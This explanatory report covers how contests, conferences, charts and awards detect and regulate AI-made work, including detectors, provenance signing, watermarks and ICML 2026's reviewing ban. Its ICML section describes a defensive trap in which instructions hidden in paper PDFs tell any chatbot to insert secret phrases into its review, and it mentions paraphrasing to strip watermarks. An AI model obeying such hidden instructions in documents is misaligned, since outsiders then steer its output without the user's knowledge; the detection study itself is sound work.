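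The consent rule binds only the prize's organisers. Publishers submit stories to the Caine that are already in print, so a journalist can scan a winning story without asking anyone, as Vara did. A published procedure should at least mean that the next accused winner doesn't have to wait while the organisers devise one. A requirement to keep drafts would also help, but the organisers did not announce one.

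### The complaint of racial bias

Many African writers and publishers saw the Caine accusation as part of a pattern. Radical Books Collective, which runs online book clubs and literary events, said accusers were targeting Black authors, including Nazir and Orélien (Mutsaka, 2026, *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*). Kundizeza suggested that the technology itself was biased. Kejera also calls detectors biased against "non-standard" English, linking to a Stanford article about the 2023 research on older detectors.

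Vara defended the software in her reply, citing Pangram's internal research and a paper from the Free University of Brussels, which found no case in which Pangram or two other detectors wrongly flagged English written by non-native speakers. The paper still recommends using such tools only as a first flag for further investigation. The clean scores of earlier Caine winners also support her, because a detector that commonly misclassified African literary English as AI should have flagged some of them.

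This is a good answer to the claim that Pangram often misclassifies African writers' work, but it does not address how people choose whom to investigate. If journalists scan the winners of African prizes more often than those of other prizes, even a perfectly accurate detector will expose more African cheats. Checking whether this has happened would require a record of which prizes people have scanned. The Commonwealth scan, however, covered every region and flagged a Maltese, a Trinidadian and an Indian writer.

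The critic Lina Abushouk, whom Global Voices also quotes, argues that the formulas for "authentic" postcolonial prose are so well established that a language model can reproduce them convincingly. If so, a person who has learned to write what juries reward may sound more like a chatbot than most writers do. A study of ordinary essays by non-native speakers could miss this effect, although the earlier winners' scores are again evidence against a large one.

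The complaint gained another example in November. A day after Philippe Jaenada received the Goncourt, he admitted using AI, Brittle Paper reported. Whether the academy applied a double standard depends on what Jaenada used AI for and how much the plagiarism claims had counted against Orélien.

### How much drafts should count

Drafts are useful evidence to the extent that honest writers can produce them more easily than cheats can. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

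odds of AI after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if AI wrote the work / chance of it if a person did)

In the earlier example, AI wrote 5% of the prize entries and the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of human work. About 2% of the flags were wrong, so the odds that AI wrote a flagged story are about 50 to 1.

The writer now produces dated drafts. If 90% of honest writers could produce them but only 30% of cheats could, the ratio in brackets is 30/90, and the odds that the story is AI-made fall to about 17 to 1, which is still a 94% probability.

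If the detector wrongly flags 10% of this kind of fiction, however, the flag alone gives odds of only 1 to 2 that the writer cheated. The same drafts reduce those odds to 1 to 6, a probability of 14%. The drafts are equally good in both cases, so whether the writer looks guilty depends on the detector's error rate, which the prize may never have measured. The calculation also assumes that a cheat who can fool the detector is no better than other cheats at producing drafts.

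Drafts will lose value as evidence of authorship as AI improves. Someone can already ask a chatbot for a clumsy first version, notes that look handwritten and three rounds of revisions. Once cheats can produce a convincing set of drafts as often as honest writers can, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the drafts no longer change the odds that a person wrote the work.

### Raw files

Photographers can prove authorship more easily than novelists, because a camera can record evidence as they work. Many cameras can save a raw file, which contains the sensor's readings before software turns them into a finished picture. A contest can ask finalists for these files and compare them with the entries. An examiner looks for objects that appear in only one version and for the patterns of noise and colour that a real sensor leaves. The frames taken just before and after also help, because a forger would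 have to invent a consistent sequence.

Examiners also need a rule about which differences matter. One British competition excludes images made "wholly or substantially" with generative AI, as well as real photographs with added synthetic content that the camera did not capture. It normally allows cropping, colour correction and dust removal (LCE Group's *AI-Generated Imagery Verification and Authenticity Policy* (2026)). An examiner can apply most of this rule by comparing the entry with the raw file.

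In 2015, before image generators were any good, the World Press Photo contest checked the images in its penultimate round against the original files and disqualified about a fifth of them. The judges had advanced those images based on the finished pictures.

Contests that do not check original files depend on judges' suspicions or entrants' confessions to identify AI images. In 2023 the German artist Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with an AI-generated image, then refused the prize and explained why. The same year, judges of a contest in Sydney wrongly suspected that Suzi Dougherty's photograph of her son beside two mannequins was AI-generated and disqualified it.

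A raw file cannot show that the scene in front of the lens was real. Someone can display an AI image on a good screen, photograph it and obtain a genuine raw file. Reflections, screen patterns or odd focus may reveal this, but only if the examiner thinks to look for them. Many phone users also have no raw file to offer, because their phones do not save one by default.

### Signed capture data

Signed capture data makes it harder for an entrant to forge a raw file or change its date. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and several camera makers. Leica released the first camera with the standard built in, the M11-P, in 2023.

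When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera calculates a hash of the image, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data. It puts the hash in a record called a manifest, along with details such as the time and the camera model. It signs the manifest with a secret key stored in the camera and attaches a certificate linking the key to the manufacturer.

A contest's software later recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. It also checks the signature with the matching public key and confirms that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts. If someone has changed a single pixel without recording the edit, the hashes will differ. Editing programs that support the standard add a new signed manifest that refers to the earlier one, so an examiner can trace the picture from camera to entry.

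A camera's signature is only as trustworthy as the camera. In September 2025 a Nikon user showed that the Z6III would sign an image it had not captured if the user imported it through the multiple-exposure mode. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked its certificates, so honest photographers also lost the proof that their pictures were authentic.

A photograph with a valid signature can also be a picture of an AI-generated image on a screen. A missing signature proves very little, because most existing cameras cannot sign files and many websites strip the manifest when someone uploads a picture. A contest could require signed files, but that would exclude entrants who cannot afford a recent camera.

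### Watermarks from the generator

While C2PA can support an honest photographer's claim, a watermark can identify AI output if the company that produces it cooperates. Google's SynthID adds watermarks to images, audio, video and text. For images, Google trains two neural networks together: one changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and the other learns to detect those changes even after someone has cropped, compressed or recoloured the picture.

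SynthID marks text by altering the choice of words. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word, or part of a word, and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Google DeepMind's method, published in Nature in 2024, uses a secret key and the few preceding words to score every candidate. In the simplest version, each score is 0 or 1. The system draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie. The full version repeats this comparison over several rounds, as in a tournament.

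Suppose the model is equally likely to write "glad" or "pleased", and the key scores "glad" 0 and "pleased" 1. The system writes "glad" only if it draws that word twice, so "pleased" appears three times in four. In another sentence the scores might be reversed, so a reader notices no general preference for either word.

Someone with the key can calculate the average score of the words in a text. Human writing should average about 0.5, because a person does not know the scores. If every word were an even choice between two candidates, text watermarked with the simple version would average 0.625. Over 400 words, the human average would typically vary by about 0.025, so the watermarked text would score higher by five times the usual variation. Over 25 words, the typical variation is 0.1, and the mark would be hard to distinguish from chance. The mark is also weaker where the model has little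 choice of words, as when it states a date or copies a quotation.

A strong SynthID signal is good evidence that Google's software produced some of the work, but not that it produced all of it. A real photograph can acquire the mark when its owner edits it with one of Google's AI tools. Rewriting a text thoroughly, or having another company's model paraphrase it, can remove the mark. An entrant can also avoid the mark by using a generator that does not add one. The Commonwealth Foundation could therefore have learned something important from a positive result on a winning story, but it could not have used a negative result to rule out AI use.

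## Banning AI outright

By banning AI, organisers make clear what they expect of people and gain grounds to exclude anyone who breaks the rule. The ban can influence even people who would never get caught, because many people keep to a rule they have agreed to. But organisers can exclude someone only if the breach is discovered. Most organisations that ban AI cannot tell how well the ban serves either purpose, because they don't know how many breaches they miss.

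In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest AI research conferences, banned AI for some of the researchers who review its submitted papers and set a trap to catch those who used it anyway. It also randomly assigned some reviewers to either the ban or a looser rule.

### A ban for people who had agreed to it

In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain why they and their fellow organisers dropped the previous year's ban on AI in all reviewing. In two small surveys of past reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to use AI. About 40% said that losing AI help with their writing would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing.

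ICML's published rules included two policies on reviewers' use of AI. Policy A prohibited AI at every stage, except for inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. Policy B let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and to polish a finished review, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on Policy A for their paper if they accepted it for their own reviewing.

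Everyone under ICML's ban, Policy A, had either asked for it or said they would accept either Policy A or Policy B, so ICML tested the ban under unusually favourable conditions.

### The hidden phrases

For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of about 170,000. They hid an instruction in the PDF telling any chatbot to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer gave the file to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, the phrases would usually appear in the review. Software searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had only noticed the instruction and commented on it.

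*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reported in March that the test caught 795 reviews by 506 Policy A reviewers, about 1% of all reviews. ICML deleted those reviews and expelled the 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of theirs. Because one author of each submission had to be nominated as a reviewer, ICML could also punish offenders by rejecting their papers, and it rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of them. That penalty also fell on co-authors, who may not have known how their colleague was reviewing.

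A penalty this heavy requires a very low false positive rate. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) designed the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* so that it would not depend on how people write. A detector that looks for typical AI wording may repeatedly and wrongly flag the same person because their natural style contains it. The organisers avoid this by choosing the hidden phrases at random, separately for each paper, so a reviewer's favourite expressions are no more likely to be chosen than any others.

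In the simplest version, each paper gets one phrase from a list of W candidates. The organisers count how often any candidate appears in any review, before looking up which phrase belongs to which paper. If people wrote every review and the count is N, then:

chance of even one false match ≤ N / W

With 100,000 candidate phrases and 1,000 chance appearances, the risk for the whole conference is at most 1%. If there are too many chance appearances, the organisers can discard the most common phrases, or the reviews that contain the most of them, before checking for matches.

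ICML reduced the risk much further by requiring two phrases. If a human review contains eight of the 170,000 phrases, the chance that both assigned phrases are among those eight is (8 × 7) / (170,000 × 169,999), or about one in 500 million. If each of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban contained eight, the chance of even one false match would be about one in 10,000. ICML reported the same figure for its actual reviews.

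A match still shows little about how the reviewer used AI. Someone who generated the whole review and someone who uploaded the paper and asked for help with a few paragraphs could both end up with the phrases in their reviews. Agarwal and colleagues said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions, and under a total ban they did not need to, because both reviewers had broken it.

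### How many violations the test missed

The 795 reviews are a minimum, because the method could miss violations. Rao and colleagues got an invented citation into 98.6% of AI reviews with their best method. ICML ran its own trials shortly before the deadline and reported only that success rates were over 80% for most models. A reviewer could also delete the phrases, or use a chatbot to understand the paper and then write the review themselves. The trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and the organisers thought it might catch only the most careless offenders.

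*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of reviewers in July, which left out those ICML had already caught using AI. Of the 732 who said they had worked under the ban, 22.5% admitted using AI. If they were typical of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban, about 2,400 people broke it without getting caught, and ICML's hidden phrases caught about one offender in six.

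The risk of losing a paper at a leading conference was not the same for every reviewer. A one-in-six chance ought to deter anyone who only wants to save a few hours, but reviewers who knew about the trap could easily avoid it, and those who did not know had no reason to be deterred. Some respondents called the method "already obsolete", partly because newer AI models could work around the hidden instructions. ICML can hide its next instruction differently, but it will have to keep changing how it does so.

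The detector Pangram gave a higher estimate of AI use than the survey. Kim and colleagues ran it on a sample of reviews, and it classed only about half of those written under the ban as human-written. Reviewers may have under-reported their AI use, and only a small minority of those eligible, 1,486 people, answered the survey. Pangram may also have flagged reviews for AI use that Policy A excused, since some grammar checkers now rewrite whole sentences with AI.

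### What the ban changed

The most informative results come from reviewers who had said they would accept either rule, whom ICML randomly assigned to the ban (1,008 reviewers) or Policy B (912). Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under Policy B. The ban therefore prevented AI writing in about one in five of the reviews that would otherwise have contained it.

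The ban had almost no effect on whether papers were accepted. ICML randomly moved a tenth of the papers whose authors had permitted review under Policy B to the ban. It accepted 27.0% of the papers it moved and 26.5% of the others, a difference easily explained by chance. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under Policy B were about 7% longer, and the senior researchers overseeing the reviews rated them very slightly higher, though roughly half of that advantage disappeared after an adjustment for length.

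Many people broke the two rules that the experiment compared, so its results cannot rule out that AI use affects peer review. On 940 papers that had reviewers from both randomised groups, the rule changed scores by 0.002 points on average (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071). If the groups' AI use differed by only 13 percentage points, as Pangram's results suggest, the effect of using AI could be about eight times as large as the effect of the rule. AI could then be raising or lowering a reviewer's score by half a point without the experiment detecting it.

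Policy A was also meant to respect authors who did not want anyone to feed their unpublished work to a chatbot, but acceptance rates cannot show whether it did.

### Artists, writers and musicians

Creative bodies can't easily copy ICML's trap, because they don't give entrants a file to work from. Several have nonetheless banned AI, some after trying a milder policy.

The Society of Illustrators, an American professional body, banned AI-generated images from its competitions in 2023. The ban was mainly a statement of the society's values. Tim O'Brien, a former president who worked on it, called it "a pro-human effort to celebrate what humans can do", according to Axios' *Illustration competitions grapple with generative AI*. Of the nine major illustration competitions Axios reviewed, three accepted AI work. The director of another, American Illustration–American Photography, said its rules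 already excluded AI because they required entrants to state that the work was entirely their own.

The Society of Illustrators also once barred digitally constructed art from its annual competition, but later admitted it. A ban can therefore be a temporary position while a profession decides what to accept, and some artists will expect the AI ban to be lifted too.

San Diego Comic-Con, the popular-culture convention, used to let artists display AI work in its art show if they labelled it and did not offer it for sale. In January 2026, after artists protested against AI work being displayed at all, the organisers barred anything made wholly or partly with AI.

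The rules of the Nebula Awards for science fiction and fantasy changed faster. In December 2025 the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association, which runs the awards, excluded works written entirely by a language model. It required authors who had used one in any other way to disclose it, and let voters decide whether that mattered. Members objected, and within days the association apologised and disqualified any work whose author had used a language model at any point in creating it.

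The association still relies on nominees to declare their use. Under the first version, an honest author who had asked a chatbot for help risked losing some votes. The new version makes that author certain to lose the nomination, but it doesn't make an author who lies any more likely to get caught. The new wording is also very broad. ICML made an exception for search engines and grammar checkers because people can now use AI in them without meaning to, but a nominee who took "at any point" literally might have to declare having looked something up.

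Bandcamp, an online shop where musicians sell directly to fans, announced a ban in January 2026 on music made "wholly or in substantial part" with AI and on using AI to impersonate other artists. The company asks users to report suspicious tracks and says it will remove music on suspicion of being AI-generated, according to TechRepublic's *Bandcamp and Sweden Hit Back Against AI-Generated Music* (2026).

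Removing music on suspicion means Bandcamp doesn't have to prove that it was made with AI. That is tolerable for listeners, who have plenty of other music, but a musician can lose income because a stranger thought a song sounded artificial. Listeners are bad at identifying AI music, so user reports are a poor basis for removal unless Bandcamp checks them against better evidence, such as the musician's recording files.

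### Organisers who closed their contests

Two organisers decided in November 2026 that they could no longer run their competitions. The Atari Homebrew Awards honoured amateur games written for Atari machines, some nearly fifty years old. Their organiser, known as James or ZeroPage Homebrew, announced on 23 November that the ninth edition would not take place. He wrote that AI could now create full games without the developer writing any code (McFerran, 2026, *'I Saw No Path Forward'*). Some developers were releasing several games a week.

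James wanted to reward games people had coded, and *AI kills another coding competition* (Chalk, 2026) quotes him as saying he was "not at all interested in giving awards" to a language model's output. *Atari Homebrew Awards suspendus face aux jeux faits par IA* (Rétrologie) describes three rules he considered. A total ban would have excluded talented programmers who had perhaps used AI only for a repetitive chore such as entering data. Admitting everything would have put games AI made in days alongside games someone had coded by hand over months. Limiting the amount of AI would have required him to measure it, and there was no accepted way to do so.

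James could not rely on developers to tell him either. Many kept quiet about their AI use, and some would not answer even when he asked several times. The awards were especially vulnerable because they had no entry process. He considered every eligible game released during the year. Unlike ICML's reviewers, the Atari developers had made no promise that they could be punished for breaking. An entry form would have let him turn away anyone who refused to answer, though people could still have lied on it.

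Gach (2026), in *Atari Homebrew Awards Canceled Over Torrent Of AI Games*, adds that leaving enforcement to the community's suspicions risked witch hunts and that testing software risked false positives. James called the decision a suspension and hopes to revive the awards once things settle down.

For 12 years, the Australian STEM Videogame Challenge invited school pupils, alone or in teams of up to four, to make a game on a set theme and submit it with a design document and a short trailer. Its organiser, the Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER), has shut it down, saying that AI had made it "harder to judge what students made themselves" and had moved the programme away from its original purpose (Parrish, 2026, *Student Game Development Competition Shut Down Because Kids Kept Submitting AI Slop*). *Zu viel KI* (Ernicke) reports that ACER will not adapt the rules and plans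 no successor.

The games were meant to show that pupils had learned something, much as essays are at a university. The design document might once have helped to show who did the work, but a chatbot can write that too.

Closing a contest guarantees that no cheat will win it, but it also excludes every honest entrant. One parent wrote that their teenage son and his friends had met regularly for several years to work on their entries, and that the son was "visibly gutted" by the news. Those meetings were valuable whether or not another team had used a chatbot. ACER might have preserved them by dropping the prizes and running the challenge as a club, since pupils have much less reason to cheat when there is nothing to win.

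### Who pays for an unenforceable ban

Some reviewers in ICML's survey argued that such restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". They would permit broad use of AI and judge reviewers by the quality of their reviews.

When some entrants in a contest ignore a ban on AI, they gain at the expense of those who obey it. Suppose a prize has 100 equally good entrants, and using AI doubles a person's chance of winning relative to someone who does without it. If everyone may use AI, each has a 1% chance. If the organisers ban it and 20 people use it anyway, each of those 20 has a 1.67% chance, while each honest entrant's chance falls by a sixth, to 0.83%.

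If more people follow the ban and only five cheat, each honest entrant's chance of winning rises to 0.95%, but each remaining cheat's chance also rises, to 1.9%. A norm therefore protects honest people when nearly everyone follows it, but that is also when a person gains most by breaking it.

ICML's results partly support the usual reply that people follow rules for reasons other than fear. Among reviewers who had used no AI and explained why, 61.7% mentioned the policy, and the randomised comparison confirms that the ban changed some reviewers' behaviour. But the comparison does not separate the effect of the norm from fear of punishment, because reviewers also knew that ICML could reject their papers. A ban is also easier to obey in reviewing than in a prize competition, because a reviewer who obeys it loses some time but is not competing against reviewers who ignore it.

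Other respondents accepted that a ban was hard to enforce but still favoured one. They thought any permitted use would gradually expand until AI was doing the whole review. The results under Policy B offer some support, since 36.5% of reviewers admitted to at least one prohibited use. However, these were often people who had already wanted to use AI, and some said they had been unsure what the policy allowed.

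A total ban is also easier to police than a partial one. Detectors struggle to tell polished text from generated text, and *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* warns that reviewers who generated their reviews can therefore claim they only polished them and the detector was wrong. That excuse fails under a total ban because polishing is also prohibited.

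Kim and colleagues conclude that, without strong enforcement, conferences may do better to build norms, give clearer guidance and reward good reviewing than to impose strict rules. Respondents often blamed their lapses on too many papers and too little time, problems a conference could address directly. NeurIPS is trying another approach in 2026 by giving some reviewers an AI tool inside its own reviewing system.

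If the aim is to reduce AI use, ICML's ban was a modest success. But 7,041 papers were submitted with the requirement that nobody use AI to review them, and Pangram classed only about half of their reviews as human-written.

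## How much AI is too much: music charts, film awards and copyright

By January 2026 a folk-pop song called "Jag vet, du är inte min", credited to an artist named Jacub, had reached number one on Spotify's Swedish chart. The journalist Emanuel Karlsten checked the records of STIM, Sweden's music rights organisation, and found five registered authors, four of them connected to the Danish music publisher Stellar. IFPI Sweden, the record industry body that compiles the country's official chart, kept the song off it under a rule against songs that are "mainly AI-generated", according to Music Business Worldwide's *AI-created track blocked from Sweden’s Official Charts*.

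Stellar acknowledged using AI tools but told Karlsten that they were only "assisting instruments" in a process that people controlled and spent many late nights on. Both sides therefore agreed that people and software had made the song together, but disagreed about whether the software had "mainly" made it.

Sweden's rule sets a threshold, so it doesn't exclude a musician who used AI only to remove some hiss, as a total ban taken literally would. But the threshold is vague, because "mainly" could refer to the sounds on the recording, the hours of work or the creative decisions. If Stellar's staff had generated two hundred versions and spent weeks choosing between them, the song would be almost all AI when measured by its sounds but almost all human when measured by hours of work, and a complete video of the sessions would not settle which measure counts.

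Applying the rule also depends on facts that the maker holds. Karlsten's records showed who had registered the song, but not who or what was singing. Vague wording makes this worse, because a maker can choose the most favorable reading of "mainly" and base a declaration on it without lying.

### IFPI's six conditions

On 30 July 2026 IFPI, the record industry's global body, published principles for all the official charts in its network (IFPI, 2026). It applied them to the charts it runs in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia, and began working with national bodies to extend them to more than 20 others, including Sweden's and Australia's. The American and British charts are not on its list.

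A recording developed with generative AI has to meet six conditions:

- Any AI service that the maker used is properly authorised and lawful.
- The recording is "substantially human made".
- It raises no concerns about manipulation, such as faked streams.
- It complies with the law, including copyright and personality rights, which can protect a singer's voice or likeness.
- Releasing it does not breach the AI service's own terms.
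- Listeners can see that the maker used AI, wherever the law or an industry labelling standard requires it.

Only the second condition sets a threshold. The rule about authorised services protects the record companies' interest in licensing their catalogues. A singer who took one backing vocal from an unlicensed generator would break it, even though the same sound from a licensed service would be allowed. A chart compiler would again have to ask the maker which service they used. Manipulation is easier to check, because a streaming company can look for suspicious patterns in its own data without knowing how a song was made.

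Compilers must leave a recording out if there is "reason to believe" that it fails any of the six criteria. This helps compilers who cannot check how a recording was made, but it shifts much of the risk of error to musicians. Someone who sang every note could lose a chart place because of a reasonable but mistaken suspicion.

### Who sang, and who played

Three weeks earlier, IFPI and seven other organisations had proposed two voluntary labels that define "substantially human" more precisely. IFPI's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program to Distinguish Generative AI* (2026) defines a track as AI-Generated if AI produced all or "the primary portion" of its creative elements. Examples are an AI lead vocal, an AI performance on a key instrument, or music generated entirely from a prompt. A track is AI-Assisted if people substantially created it and performed the lead vocal and primary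 instruments, but AI supplied some of the expressive elements.

These examples help a great deal. Whether a person sang the lead vocal is usually a yes-or-no question, even if only the people in the studio know the answer. "Key instrumental" is less definite, because drums may be in the background of a rock ballad but central to a dance track.

The labels do not cover lyrics or composition "at this point", so a band could perform a song that a chatbot wrote without having to label it. Steve Canfield, a former professional composer, objects to this omission in Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026). He points out that Apple Music had introduced a tag for AI composition and lyrics four months before. But he also gives a fair reason for the industry's choice, which is that software can find traces of AI generation in audio, while nothing in a chord progression or a second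 verse shows who thought of it.

### Australia's version

The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) adopted its own version in August, after a dispute over a cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" by the Queensland DJ Josh Fawaz. The cover had reached number two on ARIA's chart of Australian singles in May. Fawaz later updated the credits to disclose that AI had generated the vocals and drums.

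From the chart dated 31 August, ARIA (2026) excludes recordings that are not substantially human made, using the July labels to decide which ones qualify. It left out IFPI's condition about authorised AI services because licensing deals between music and AI companies are still developing. However, the entry criteria for its annual awards include that condition, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks AI-generated recordings from Australia’s official charts*.

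ARIA also lists uses too minor to matter, such as AI mastering, AI drum machines and short AI samples in the background. The exemption for drum machines can conflict with the exclusion of key instrumental performances, at least in dance music, where the drums may be a key part. ARIA accepts that it will have to judge recordings case by case and expects this "to get harder before it gets easier".

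ARIA's rules leave it unclear whether a human must have written the song. ARIA says "substantially human made" means that human creative input is "the primary driver of the work", and that input could include writing the words and tune. But the labels it applies cover neither, and its examples concern singing, playing and music generated from a prompt. So the gap Canfield complained of may remain.

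ARIA learns about AI use first from the people who submit releases, who must all declare how they used generative AI. If someone raises a credible concern, ARIA contacts the rights holder and considers their evidence before deciding. A dissatisfied rights holder can appeal to a committee and then to ARIA's board, whose decision is final.

This procedure is fairer than "reason to believe" requires, but ARIA keeps disputes and decisions confidential under its code of practice and will not publish a list of excluded recordings. Because the rule is vague, past decisions are the best guide to where the line is, and musicians will not be able to read them. The committee consists of senior executives from ARIA's member companies. Executives from a member's competitors can help decide its dispute, though its own staff cannot. Independent artists worry that labels will use the rule to keep them off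 the charts. They have some protection because the board includes representatives of independent labels and artists.

ARIA can remove a recording retroactively, withdraw its gold or platinum accreditation and demand the return of a number one award. These penalties mostly take back what the maker would not have received after an honest declaration. Someone with a fully generated song therefore has little to lose by lying, since declaring it would rule out a chart place anyway. For serious or repeated breaches, ARIA can also exclude a supplier from the charts until it shows that it is fit to return, which should worry a record company with hundreds of releases much more than a producer with one.

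Songs excluded from the charts can still earn royalties. Catherine Strong, a sociologist of popular music, told Information Age's *ARIA bans AI-generated music from Australian charts* that the effect on income might be too small to discourage anyone from making such songs. She also said that the system depends on self-reporting and that it might be hard to show a song had passed the threshold. ARIA said, for example, that the Fawaz cover did not meet the new requirements "based on information provided by the artist".

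Under the same code, the charts are meant to report accurately the music Australians consume. Leaving out a popular recording makes them less accurate. ARIA replies that the charts celebrate and record the success of human music. Many listeners seem to agree. In a November 2026 survey for Deezer, 60% of respondents wanted fully AI-generated tracks kept out of major charts. But ARIA also represents record companies that lose sales and chart places to AI music, so it has a commercial reason to define the charts this way.

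### What streaming platforms can detect

Streaming companies can check some of what musicians declare. Deezer runs its detector on the music it receives. It counted about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and nearly 75,000 in April 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) reported for the company that the daily count had reached nearly 90,000 by October 2026, more than half of all new music on peak days.

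These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams, and the company found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated music in 2025 were fraudulent. If the same share is fraudulent now, genuine listening to such tracks could be less than half a percent of all streams. IFPI's condition about manipulation could then deal with most AI streams without anyone having to decide who made the music. The threshold would matter for the few AI songs that people want to hear, which are the ones likely to reach a chart.

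Deezer also reports that 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined in October already had a fully AI-generated track in their playlists, although 74% of streaming users in its survey thought they had none. The two figures are hard to compare because they come from different groups of people. The 57% may also be too high, because a detector is more likely to wrongly flag at least one track in a longer playlist. If it wrongly flagged one human track in a thousand at random, 39% of people with 500 tracks, all made by humans, would appear to have at least one AI track. At an error rate of one in ten thousand, 5% would.

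False flags are also a bigger problem for charts than for new uploads, because AI tracks are much rarer among popular songs. Suppose a detector caught 95% of AI tracks and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones. If half of new uploads were AI-generated, only about 1% of its flags would be wrong. If 2% of chart contenders were AI-generated, about a third of its flags would be wrong, and a chart compiler who treated every flag as "reason to believe" would exclude many real singers.

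Deezer's own penalty is milder. It labels the tracks it detects and stops recommending them, and it has promised a setting that will let listeners remove them from search results. A musician whose track is wrongly labelled still loses some listeners, but doesn't lose a number one position in the charts.

The detector also provides only part of the information needed to apply a threshold rule. Deezer's figures count fully AI-generated tracks. For a mixed recording, a chart compiler would still need to know which parts came from AI, how much they mattered and, if songwriting counts, who wrote the song. Deezer says it can extend the detector to other generators if it has suitable examples, so tracks from a new generator could go undetected for a while.

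### Labelling the chart, or dividing the award

The American chart publisher Billboard has no eligibility rule like ARIA's. "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country digital song sales in November 2025, as DW reported. In August 2026 Billboard promised to identify the songs on its charts that use AI. It has used Deezer's detector to identify such songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Luminate launches AI music identification framework*.

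Luminate, the company that supplies Billboard's data, is preparing its own labels. It will label songs "AI Generated" only if it confirms they are fully AI-created, and artists "Human" only if it has individually cleared them. Most songs and artists will have neither label, because Luminate is starting with popular music from 2023 or later. If an artist has no label, Luminate has not determined whether they are human or AI.

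A chart that labels songs can still report what people bought. Mistakes are also easier to fix, since Luminate can correct a label without having to work out who should have been number one. But "fully AI-created" is a threshold too, set at 100%. ASCAP, BMI and SOCAN, which collect royalties for North American songwriters, use a similar one. They tell writers not to register fully AI-generated works but accept partially generated ones. This threshold is much clearer than "substantially human" but much easier to get around, since rewriting one verse of a generated song arguably makes it only partially AI-generated.

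The Grammy Awards allow different uses of AI in different categories. Since 2023 only human creators have been eligible, and a work with no human authorship cannot enter any category. Harvey Mason Jr., head of the Recording Academy, which organises the awards, said at the time that it would consider songs with an AI voice or AI instruments. *And the award goes to AI ft. humans* (Kim, 2023) reported that in a songwriting category, a human must have written most of the song. The changes for the 2027 awards described in *The Grammys add 5 new categories* (Sherman, 2026) concern new categories, voting and the best new artist award.

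A song with an AI lead vocal could therefore compete for a songwriting Grammy while ARIA kept it off the Australian chart. Judging each contribution separately makes the threshold more sensible, because a songwriting jury can ignore whether AI made the drum part. It does little for enforcement, because songwriting, unlike the other contributions, leaves no evidence in the recording of whether a person or AI did it.

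### The Oscars move from neutrality to human authorship

The film academy's first rule on AI set no fixed threshold. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* (2025) stated that AI tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination", and that voters should consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship". These statements are hard to reconcile, because if voters give more credit for more human authorship, using AI for a film's central creative work harms its chances. Each voter had to decide how much human authorship mattered, usually without knowing what the filmmakers had done.

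A year later the academy added firmer rules for the acting and writing awards. For films released in 2026, an acting nominee's role must be "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", and a screenplay must be "human-authored" (Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars*, 2026). The academy may also ask filmmakers for more information about their use of AI. According to Mouriquand's *Oscars*, it kept the neutral sentence from 2025 for films in general.

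The word "demonstrably" means that a film's makers must be able to show that a person gave the performance. They usually can, because actors work in front of a crew and the production keeps the footage. A screenwriter may work alone for a year and have only drafts as evidence, and a chatbot can produce drafts too. The academy has applied much the same principle to acting and writing, but it will find the acting rule far easier to enforce.

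Even the acting rule is unclear in some cases. Editors and effects artists have long altered performances after filming, and AI can now change an actor's face, voice or accent. The academy would not say whether an AI-generated performance of the late Val Kilmer would qualify, and promised to consider such cases individually. It is just as unclear whether a script counts as "human-authored" if the writer asks a chatbot for ten endings and rewrites one.

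### Copyright protects the human part

American copyright law also requires a human author, but it can protect some parts of a work and not others. In March 2025, in Thaler v. Perlmutter, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register an image because the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had listed his AI system as its only author. The court didn't decide how much a person must contribute, since Thaler's application had claimed no human contribution.

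The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report on copyright and AI that prompts alone do not give people enough control over the output of current AI systems to count as its authors. People can still hold copyright in their own material that remains perceptible in the output, and in the creative way they select, arrange or modify what the AI produced.

Under this approach, the office looks for human control and gives no credit for effort. Jason Allen told the office that he had used at least 624 prompts to make an image with the generator Midjourney. The office refused to register it in 2023 because he would not exclude the AI-generated parts from his claim, and he sued the following year. Stellar's late nights would not have helped it under this approach either, unless its staff had written or performed something audible in the song.

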